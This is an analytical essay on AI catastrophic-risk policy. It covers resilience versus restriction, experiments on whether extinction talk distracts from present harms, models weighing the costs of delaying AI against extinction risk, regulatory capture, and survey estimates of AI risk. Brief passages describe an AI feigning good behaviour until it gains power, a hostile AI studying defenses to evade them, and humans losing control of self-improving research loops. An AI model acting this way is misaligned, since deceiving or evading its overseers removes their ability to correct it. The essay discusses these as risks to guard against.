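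If we leave out the 10^16 lives, the extra weight is probably modest, though nobody can say exactly how large it is. If the other reasons made extinction twice as bad as the deaths alone, $10 billion of spending on AI safety would break even by lowering the chance of extinction by about 1 in 130,000 instead of 1 in 65,000. That would matter for a program that narrowly fails the ordinary test, but it would make little difference to someone who thinks the risk is a thousand times too small to justify the money.

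## The view that present harms and general resilience should come first

Some writers put other dangers ahead of extinction. AI systems already make biased decisions and help people fake images, and epidemics and cyberattacks will continue whether or not an AI catastrophe happens. These writers want governments to deal with present harms first and to build resilience, the capacity to absorb and recover from harm whatever its cause. Some also think that strict limits on AI would increase the danger.

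The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor stated this view most fully in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades and stayed under human control. They stressed in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025).

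### Why AI might spread slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and changing how people and organizations work. The last step is usually the slowest. Electric power did little to raise productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station opened, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganize work. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

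Adoption is even slower where mistakes can kill. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In real hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours because it could lose games without hurting anyone, but developers of self-driving cars have needed more than two decades of careful trials.

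Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI system needs power as well as ability to cause a catastrophe. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they expect organizations to let systems make important decisions only after they have proved reliable in less important ones. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as fast as possible and it stole them, its owners would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

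A system that behaved well until it had power would pass all these tests. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem and think developers can detect it with help from other AI systems. They call catastrophic loss of control a "speculative" risk, meaning that research might show the true risk to be zero. Research might also show that the risk is real, so calling it speculative is a better reason to fund the research than to ignore the danger.

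### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy, so they look for measures that would help in many possible futures. They sort proposals for resilience into four groups.

| Kind of measure | Examples | If people can keep control of AI | If a superintelligent AI could escape control |
|---|---|---|---|
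| Protecting society's foundations | A free press, fair labor markets | Helps | Helps |
| Preparing for technical defenses and good policy | Research on AI risks, transparency rules, more technical experts in government | Helps | Helps |
| Direct defenses | Early warning systems, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Helps | Helps |
| Spreading AI widely | Open models, more competition, several regulators instead of one | Helps | May make control harder |

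Narayanan and Kapoor call the first three groups "no regret" policies. These policies still cost money that a government could spend on guardrails or hospitals, and the essay contains no budget. It also has no equivalent of Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit test, which a finance minister could use to decide how much to spend.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in itself. For example, researchers know little about how criminals and terrorists use AI, and the main public database of AI incidents relies on news reports. Better monitoring and more varied research could replace some of the guesswork. They would also count the evidence a policy produces as one of its benefits.

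People who hold this view would place most defenses against misuse outside the AI model. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no way to determine whether the email is for marketing or phishing, so training it to refuse bad requests has limited value. Email filters and browser warnings can stop phishing regardless of who or what wrote the message. For biological weapons, the equivalent defense is to screen attempts to obtain the materials.

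Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation, their term for keeping powerful AI in a few hands through licenses, export controls or bans on open models. They doubt that governments could enforce it, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and training costs keep falling. They also think it would add new dangers. If most businesses relied on the same few models, an attacker who found a flaw in one could use it against all of them, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A country that relied on restrictions might neglect its other defenses and be unprepared when somebody stole a model. Defenders who obeyed the rules would also lose useful tools, while determined attackers would train their own models.

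This last point is convincing for hostile states, which can afford to train their own models, but less so for a small terrorist group, which restrictions might hold back for some time. These objections apply mainly to rules about who may have powerful AI. They apply much less to requiring companies to test their models for dangerous abilities, which barely changes the number of developers unless the tests are very expensive.

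### The 2026 restatement

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* when they announced a new research organization, STABL. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and call advanced AI transformative, but they think human and organizational change will determine how quickly its effects occur.

Kapoor and colleagues chart the debate by how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the obstacles between a capable AI and its effects. In their account, many AI executives see the potential but overlook the obstacles. So do some of the industry's harshest critics, who focus on slowing the technology because they assume nothing else could limit it. Others see the obstacles but treat existing professions and rules as fixed. Kapoor and colleagues want to take both the potential and the obstacles seriously,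 which in medicine would mean asking how to speed up drug trials as well as drug discovery.

The new version gives more attention to recursive self-improvement. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor expected automation of AI research to increase gradually and thought regulators were right to focus on how people use AI rather than on how companies develop it. Now Kapoor and colleagues plan regular tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended research. In the first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. AI has advanced rapidly on tasks where success is easy to check, and Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between those tasks and open-ended research.

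In a comment on a chart of automation at Anthropic, Narayanan cited software as a precedent. Many companies now have AI write nearly all their code, but they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. He also warned, however, that people could lose control if AI research became a closed loop without them, and he called that loop a better target for regulation than computing power. This is a considerable change in his position, because such a rule would restrict development itself. It also brings him closer to the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute, whose letter to the prime minister was mainly about the same danger.

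Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected part of the defenses against AI risk. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* similarly argues that people discuss in detail how to build AI and align it (make it act as people intend), but seldom discuss how to prepare society for it. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Hundreds of global technology experts call for resilience infrastructure and radical change* reports that most of the technology experts in a 2026 survey also wanted a coordinated effort on resilience.

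The US government spends hundreds of times as much on pandemic defense as on its center for testing AI, though pandemic defense could still be badly underfunded. This view differs from Shulman and Thornley's less in practice than in theory, since nearly all the money in their program would go to pandemic defenses.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

A separate argument for putting present harms first is that attention is limited and the risk of extinction gets too much of it. Someone could accept this argument even if they expected AI to spread quickly.

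The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh made a moderate version of the case in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (2025). Kasirzadeh considers existential risk a legitimate subject but thinks a narrow focus on extinction sidelines the engineers who are fixing today's unreliable systems. Kasirzadeh adds that this focus may persuade the public that safeguards matter only in extreme situations, and make practical lawmakers suspect that the concerns are science fiction. The paper's proposals are mandatory security tests for AI in safety-critical settings, a confidential database of near misses like the one in aviation, independent bodies to audit models, and free tools to help smaller developers and regulators monitor them.

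Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, put it more strongly, complaining that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" discussion of AI that September. The triggers were a security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Sinha objects equally to utopian promises about AI and thinks both kinds of language misdirect public concern.

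The argument has several steps, and each could fail. Critics often say, for instance, that warnings of extinction attract investment by making AI sound powerful. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the resulting rush increased people's fears. Even if the warnings did bring in money, they wouldn't necessarily leave less attention for present harms.

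Kasirzadeh's own evidence suggests that concern about extinction had not crowded out other research, at least by late 2023. Kasirzadeh and Balint Gyevnar reviewed 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety published up to November 2023. Only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction, and about two-thirds proposed or tested practical remedies. The review also supports the claim that public debate gives a misleading picture of the field.

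### Experiments on competing concerns

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the argument on individuals. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in all: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance and balanced the samples by gender and ideology.

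In each experiment, Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one about existential risks, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about benefits of AI. The fourth read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

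The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the average ratings. The adjusted *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the large number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
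| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

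The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm without making them consistently less worried about immediate harm. Only one result suggests distraction, the fall of 0.42 points in May, and it did not recur in the larger June experiment. Participants also thought AI was more capable of causing, and more likely to cause, immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

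This is good evidence against a simple form of the distraction argument, in which reading about extinction makes people care less about bias. But participants read a few headlines once, and years of news coverage could have different effects. Participants could also rate every harm highly, while a legislature has limited time and must choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, likewise says that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but don't settle what happens to funding and regulators' attention.

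Studies suggest that the risk of extinction motivates people to act less than other AI harms do. In March 2026 the research group Social Change Lab had 3,467 British adults read about different AI harms and measured their willingness to act. On its index, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14, according to the forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. Social Change Lab also works on climate movements and discloses on its funding page, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, that it has received money from the Climate Emergency Fund, but it assigned the topics at random and registered the trial in advance. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), by Trippenbach and colleagues, tested messages on 1,063 people and also found that existential risk came last, with jobs and children at the top.

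Neither study tested whether one worry displaces another, but both make it harder to believe that fear of extinction is using up the public's energy. Local campaigns against data centers have drawn far more support than protests about extinction. Lawmakers have also acted on some present harms. The same post notes that California passed a law on AI companion chatbots and that Britain extended its Online Safety Act to cover chatbots. Nobody knows whether lawmakers would have done more if fewer people had been talking about extinction.

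Experts' worries are also spread widely. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose, from 24 kinds of AI risk, the three that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), centralization of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%, so even the top concern got only about twice that share. Because the question covered only those years, it may miss the concerns of people who expect the worst dangers later.

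### Where resilience may fail

The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that resilience works best against harms that leave people able to respond. After an epidemic or a cyberattack, survivors can repair the damage and prepare for the next one. Kasirzadeh points out that aircraft inspections became strict through decades of learning from failures. But each failure killed at most a few hundred people, and engineers could still study the wreckage. If humanity permanently lost control of AI, people might not get a second attempt.

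A hostile AI system could also adapt. Unlike a virus, a capable system might study a country's defenses and look for ways around them. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that secure infrastructure would protect against uncontrolled AI as it does against human attackers, by making it harder to gain power. This is true up to a point, but how well this works depends on how much more capable the system is than the people and AI tools defending against it.

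Slow adoption may give less protection than people who hold this view expect. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, divides the view that superintelligence is near into three claims: AI will soon automate most AI research, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than people, and those systems will soon transform the world. The history of electricity is mostly relevant to the third claim. An AI company could have a dangerous system in its own laboratory while hospitals were still deciding whether to buy an older one.

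*It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) explains that in summer 2026, badly designed experiments at AI companies led to cyberattacks on Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States. Narayanan and Kapoor had expected risks to come mainly from deployment, but the companies had not released the models involved, so rules that apply only when a product reaches customers would have come too late. Better cybersecurity could still have limited the damage, because the attacks were on ordinary computer systems. The incidents suggest that resilience is still useful but needs to be combined with some oversight of development.

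### A measure for both dangers and a measure for one

Early detection of pathogens is useful whichever side is right about AI. A national system would regularly test wastewater for the genetic material of new pathogens, so officials could learn of an outbreak before hospitals filled up. If infections double every three days, an outbreak found 15 days sooner has about 1/32 as many infections. The test would be much the same whether the pathogen came from an animal, a laboratory accident or a terrorist with an AI assistant.

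On Shulman and Thornley's figures, such a system would cost about $12 billion a year. A pandemic that costs $16 trillion and has a 1% chance of happening each year causes an expected loss of $160 billion a year, so the system would pay for itself if it prevented about 8% of that loss. If AI raised the yearly chance to 1.5%, the system would need to prevent only about 5%. People could support it without considering AI, though concern about AI would give them another reason to. To act on a warning, officials would also need vaccines, protective equipment and a plan for using them. The system would do nothing against an uncontrolled AI that attacked by other means.

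Open models are useful only if people can keep control of AI. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy and run the model. A small software company can use it to search its own code for flaws, outside researchers can study it, and society relies less on a few suppliers. But if a model could escape control, publishing it would be dangerous, because anyone could remove its safety training and nobody could recall the copies.

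Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this conflict. They recommend cautiously promoting open models for now and being ready to change course if AI develops differently from what they expect. But a government that changed course could only stop later releases, because the models already published would remain in circulation. So although a government can test wastewater without knowing how likely loss of control is, it would need at least a rough idea before allowing the most capable models to become public.

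## The view that too much caution costs lives

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose some restrictions on AI because they expect the restrictions to backfire. A broader objection is that slowing AI would lead to more deaths even if the restrictions worked as intended. AI may help researchers find cures and may prevent crashes, so people could die during a delay whom the technology would have saved. These deaths are hard to notice because nobody can identify which patients would have been saved by a drug that didn't exist yet.

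The objection applies much more to slowing AI than to spending on safety. If a government gives $10 billion to researchers who test models for dangerous abilities, taxpayers lose $10 billion, but cures arrive about when they would have anyway. If it bans companies from training stronger models for a year, it spends almost nothing but may postpone a year of medical progress and economic growth. Some measures both slow AI and fund safety, such as the tax on AI chips that Jones favors. The only cost in Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit test is money, so the test can't show whether a pause would be worthwhile.

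### The cost of a year's delay

Bostrom (2026) writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year. If AI would eventually prevent a tenth of these deaths, delaying all its discoveries by a year would lead to 6.2 million more deaths. Extinction would kill 8.2 billion people, so the delay would save lives on balance if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.076 percentage points (6.2 million ÷ 8.2 billion).

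| Share of deaths that AI would eventually prevent | Lives lost through a year's delay | Cut in extinction risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 620,000 | 1 in 13,000 |
| 10% | 6.2 million | 1 in 1,300 |
| 50% | 31 million | 1 in 260 |
| 100% | 62 million | 1 in 130 |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. The share should exclude deaths that other research would have prevented at about the same time. The table counts every death equally, although most people who die each year are old and would gain only a few years from a typical cure.

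A delay need not affect every use of AI. If self-driving cars eventually prevented half of American road deaths, delaying them by a year would lead to about 20,000 more deaths. But a rule that covered only the most capable new models might not delay the cars at all.

### Extra road deaths after September 2001

A precaution against one danger can expose people to another, which economists call a risk-risk trade-off. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, although driving the same distance was more dangerous. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated in 2006 that this led to about 1,500 additional road deaths over the next twelve months, six times the number of passengers and crew who died on the four hijacked planes. In 2009, Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon adjusted for weather and other factors and estimated 327 additional deaths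 a month in late 2001 and as many as 2,300 in all.

These estimates depend on how many people would have died on the roads without the attacks, which nobody can observe. Jenny Su and colleagues argued in 2009 that stress and impaired driving explained the increase better than a shift from planes to cars.

Government rules can have the same effect as fear. In an earlier study, Blalock and his colleagues estimated that screening all checked bags reduced the number of air passengers by about 6%, and that the extra driving killed about 130 people in the last three months of 2002. Strengthened cockpit doors, by contrast, made hijacking harder without giving anyone a reason to drive. Safety research resembles the doors, while a general pause on AI is more like the baggage rule. Researchers could estimate the baggage rule's side effect because they knew how dangerous driving was, but they have no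 such figure for how many people would die because of a delay to AI.

### Jones on growth and extinction

Before his work on safety spending, Jones wrote *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), a working paper on how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster growth. It became a journal article in 2024, but the figures below are from the working paper.

In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a yearly chance *δ* of killing everyone. Jones says that he made up the values of *δ* for illustration. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

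*δ* × *v* < *g*

Here *g* is the growth rate, and *v* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones values a year of an American's life at about $250,000 and yearly consumption at about $40,000, so *v* is about 6. If *δ* is 1%, the risk from the first year of AI is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, and the gain is 10%. As people get richer, they value extra years of life more highly relative to extra goods. Once *v* reaches 10, the loss equals the gain and they should turn the AI off.

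How soon this happens depends on *θ*, which again measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

| *θ* | Best time to run the AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 27% | 2% |

When *θ* is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction, however rich people already are, so they should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. When *θ* is 2 or more, satisfaction has a ceiling, and people should stop much sooner. The answer also depends heavily on the danger, *δ*. If *δ* is 2%, the danger in the first year is as bad as losing 12% of consumption, so people should never turn the AI on for any of these values of *θ*.

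Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk. Society either adopts AI and immediately faces some chance of extinction, or never adopts it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite at once, and the death rate either stays the same or halves. The table shows the largest risk of extinction worth accepting in each case.

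| *θ* | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

The 4.9% can be worked out by hand. When *θ* is 2, a year's satisfaction is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's. It is 6 now and could never exceed 7. Jones in effect discounts the future by 1% a year, and the 1% death rate brings the total to 2%. The value of the future is then:

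- without AI, 7 ÷ 0.02 − 1 ÷ (0.02 + 0.02) = 325
- with AI, 7 ÷ 0.02 − 1 ÷ (0.02 + 0.10) = 341.7

AI is worth the gamble if the chance of survival times 341.7 exceeds 325, so the risk of not surviving must be below 1 − 325 ÷ 341.7, or 4.9%.

If AI also halves the death rate, the 0.02 in the second line becomes 0.015, which raises the value of the future to 458 and the largest acceptable risk to 29%. Growth can only raise each year's satisfaction from 6 towards 7, but a longer life adds whole years, each worth nearly 7. Jones says that mortality reductions and extinction risk are "in the same units", since both change people's chance of being alive.

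Halving the death rate would double life expectancy in the model from 100 years to 200, which is a lot to assume. But under the same formula, the cutoff for acceptable extinction risk is about 5% even if AI lowers the death rate by only a tenth and doesn't speed up growth. People who expect AI to bring real medical progress can therefore accept a noticeable risk of extinction without expecting extraordinary wealth.

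These cutoffs compare adopting AI now with never adopting it, but most proposals for caution would only delay adoption. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait while the risk can still be reduced. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024), a forum post, extends Jones's model to include pauses. After correcting an error in the code in August 2025, Houlden found cases where a pause was the best choice.

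### Bostrom on when to launch superintelligence

Bostrom's paper is about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. His earlier argument was based on 10^16 future lives, but here he considers only people who are already alive, most of whom will die within decades if nothing changes. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who would otherwise die.

His simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that a successful superintelligence would cure aging and keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it at once lengthens the average life when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below 97%. If success would add only 20 years to the average life, the cutoff falls to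 33%.

The 97% depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as one now. If Jones's model used Bostrom's 1,400-year lives and kept its own 1% discount rate, its cutoff would be about 50% when *θ* is 2.

Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while researchers make the technology safer. The next table gives the wait that maximizes average life expectancy, without discounting.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Initial risk 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
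|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | No wait | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | No wait | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits are best when the initial risk is high and falls at a moderate pace. If the risk hardly falls, people die waiting for little benefit, and if it falls quickly, a short wait is enough. Discounting lengthens many waits. At a 3% discount rate, an initial risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year justifies waiting 29 years instead of launching at once.

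The waits are short in large part because of one simplification. To get a life expectancy of 40 years, Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, whatever their age. The real figure is about 0.76%, because most people alive now are far from old age. In the row where the risk falls by 10% a year, his assumption makes waiting worthwhile only if the initial risk is above 19%. With the real death rate, the threshold is about 6%. For an initial risk of 20%, a rough recalculation gives a best wait of nine or ten years instead of eight months.

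In a more detailed version of the model, safety work speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study. The best policy is then often to develop superintelligence quickly and pause for months or a few years before full use, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He thinks a badly designed pause could do harm. It might come too early and discredit later warnings, or drive the work to less careful countries. Computing power could also accumulate during the pause and cause a sudden jump in capabilities when it ends, and a temporary ban might become permanent.

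He adds that the best launch date differs between people. Someone who is 85 or seriously ill has little to lose from an early launch and may not live to see a late one, while a healthy 20-year-old has time to wait.

### Irreversible harm as a reason to wait

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion, favoring gradual adoption. They model an economy in which each industry can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one but may turn out to have very harmful uses. If a disaster happens, some industries that have switched can't switch back. Adopting the technology gradually limits how much of the economy is stuck with it, and each year without a disaster is evidence that it is safe.

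In their example, the technology starts with a 20% chance of being disastrous. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years on average to appear. After 20 years without one, the chance has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. Half of the industries that have switched can't go back, and the damage in each is one to five times its output. With these numbers, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

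In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should spread more slowly, partly because they assume more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Also, when growth is nearly as high as the discount rate (4% in their example), most of the benefit lies far in the future, so missing the first few years gives up little of it.

The contrast with Bostrom comes mainly from what people lose by waiting. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, they lose some output, but the economy still gets the better technology later. In Bostrom's model, some people die before the technology launches. Both models are incomplete, since Acemoglu and Lensman leave out lives that the technology might save and Bostrom assumes that it nearly abolishes death from disease and old age.

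Acemoglu and Lensman also expect companies to adopt the technology too fast, because they get the profits from using it but bear only part of the damage. As one remedy, they consider letting industries with little potential for harm use the technology freely and restricting the others until the danger looks small enough. Under such a rule, a government might keep AI out of power station controls but allow it for drug design, which would avoid many of the deaths that a general delay could cause.

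### Future generations and consent

Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of his calculation, and including them would make delay easier to justify. Someone who dies a year before a cure never benefits from it, but people not yet born still could. If humanity could last a billion years, as Bostrom supposed in his earlier work, a year's delay would take away roughly a billionth of its future. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in a billion would then be enough to justify the delay. He notes that he argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile from this standpoint. The argument would not apply to a ban that became permanent, since future people would lose the benefits too.

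Jones found that giving more weight to the future doesn't always favor caution. When he lowered the discount rate in the case of infinite consumption with *θ* at 2, the acceptable risk fell from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI left the death rate unchanged, but rose from 30% to 91% if AI halved it, because all later generations would live longer too. Part of that increase comes from his assumption that birth rates stay constant, which makes the population grow faster when people live longer. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50%.

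In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom doesn't mention the problem of consent. He thinks that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but that developers should have the support of at least a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000.

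The surgery comparison is weak here because a patient can refuse an operation, while a launch would expose everyone to the risk at once, whether or not they agreed. Averages also don't show who dies and who benefits. By the calculation that gives the 97% cutoff, it would be equally acceptable to kill 97 people out of 100 so that the other three could live for 1,400 years. However, a delay also imposes a risk on people who haven't agreed to it, including patients who would gladly accept the risk of a launch. The need for consent is therefore a reason to let the public decide, and the public might not choose to wait.

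In the comments on the forum version of Bostrom's paper, one critic argued that the calculation misrepresents even people alive now, since they care a lot about humanity's future. Another reader answered that falling birth rates and short-sighted politics suggest they don't. A commenter expected people to quote the paper as general support for speeding up AI. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't defend the paper's standpoint as the correct one overall, but that it might form part of a more plausible view.

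Safety work can also bring useful AI sooner. Hospitals, for example, could adopt a diagnostic tool earlier if they had good evidence that it worked. Bostrom compared launch dates with and without safety tests in eight scenarios. In four, the tests shortened the average wait, in one case from 6.3 years to 4.2, because good results gave decision-makers the confidence to launch. In the other four, the tests lengthened it. Acemoglu and Lensman likewise say that faster adoption can become the best policy if regulation prevents misuse.

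### The charge of regulatory capture

In American politics, people who make this objection are often suspicious about who benefits from the rules. In December 2026, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly his AI "czar", criticized proposals by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as regulatory capture. This means that an industry has shaped regulation to serve itself, for instance by supporting requirements that its smaller rivals can't afford. Amodei's proposals included mandatory risk assessments and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help to build the next one. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all called for strict limits on the same day. But *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described the reception of Amodei's ideas outside Anthropic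 as chilly.

Sacks had already rejected the case for such rules in September. He told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), he wanted product liability rather than government approval to discipline AI companies. He thought companies that wanted to slow down could do so without asking for anything in return.

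The suspicion of capture is reasonable, and agreement among the largest companies doesn't remove it, since all of them might gain from rules that keep out competitors. If the rules had that effect, patients and other customers could wait longer for useful products and pay more for them. But a company can profit from a rule that also protects the public, as makers of airbags did when the US government required airbags in cars. The suspicion is a good reason to have people outside the industry write the rules, but it is little help in judging how large the danger is.

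Liability works well for harms that a company can pay for. The prospect of lawsuits gives a maker of self-driving cars a strong reason to prevent crashes without making it wait for a regulator's permission. At the Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million per life, however, an AI disaster that killed a million Americans would cause losses of $14.2 trillion, far more than any company could pay. Companies have little financial reason to prevent the worst outcomes because much smaller losses would bankrupt them, and after human extinction nobody would be left to sue.

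## How likely an AI catastrophe is, and whether the estimates can guide policy

Published estimates of AI risk range from well below the risk of dying on the road to hundreds of times above it. They come from surveys, forecasting panels and individuals' guesses. Some count only extinction, while others include disasters that most people would survive, or a future in which people have no control over their lives.

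### Surveys and forecasting panels

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues conducted one of the largest surveys of AI researchers, questioning 2,778 people who had recently published in leading AI journals and conferences (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025). Each participant asked directly about extinction saw one of three versions of the question, chosen at random.

| What AI might cause | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
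|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The averages (16.2% for the first version and 14.4% for the third) were much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. All three versions count permanent disempowerment, which need not kill anyone, so the answers may overstate the chance of death. Grace ran another survey in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* still described its results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

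The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, gave people much longer to think. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, recruited 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, people who had been unusually good at predicting events, mostly political and economic ones. The rest were specialists in AI or other dangers. All the participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and competed for prizes. Hadshar, who summarized the AI forecasts with the institute, explains that nobody could score predictions for 2100 in time to award the prizes, so the organizers rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers.

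The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel of experts. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's answers from May and June 2026 for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The table shows the median forecasts from the tournament and the panel.

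| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts, 2022 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| | Experts, 2026, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
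| | Experts, 2026, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Estimates vary widely around the medians. A quarter of the tournament's AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.25% or less, and another quarter put it at 12% or more. The 2026 experts, even when told to assume rapid progress, gave a slightly lower figure for 2100 than the experts of 2022, but the two groups contained different people, so this is weak evidence about whether opinion has changed. Attitudes to policy may have changed more. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, only 35% of the researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed said that slower progress would make them most optimistic.

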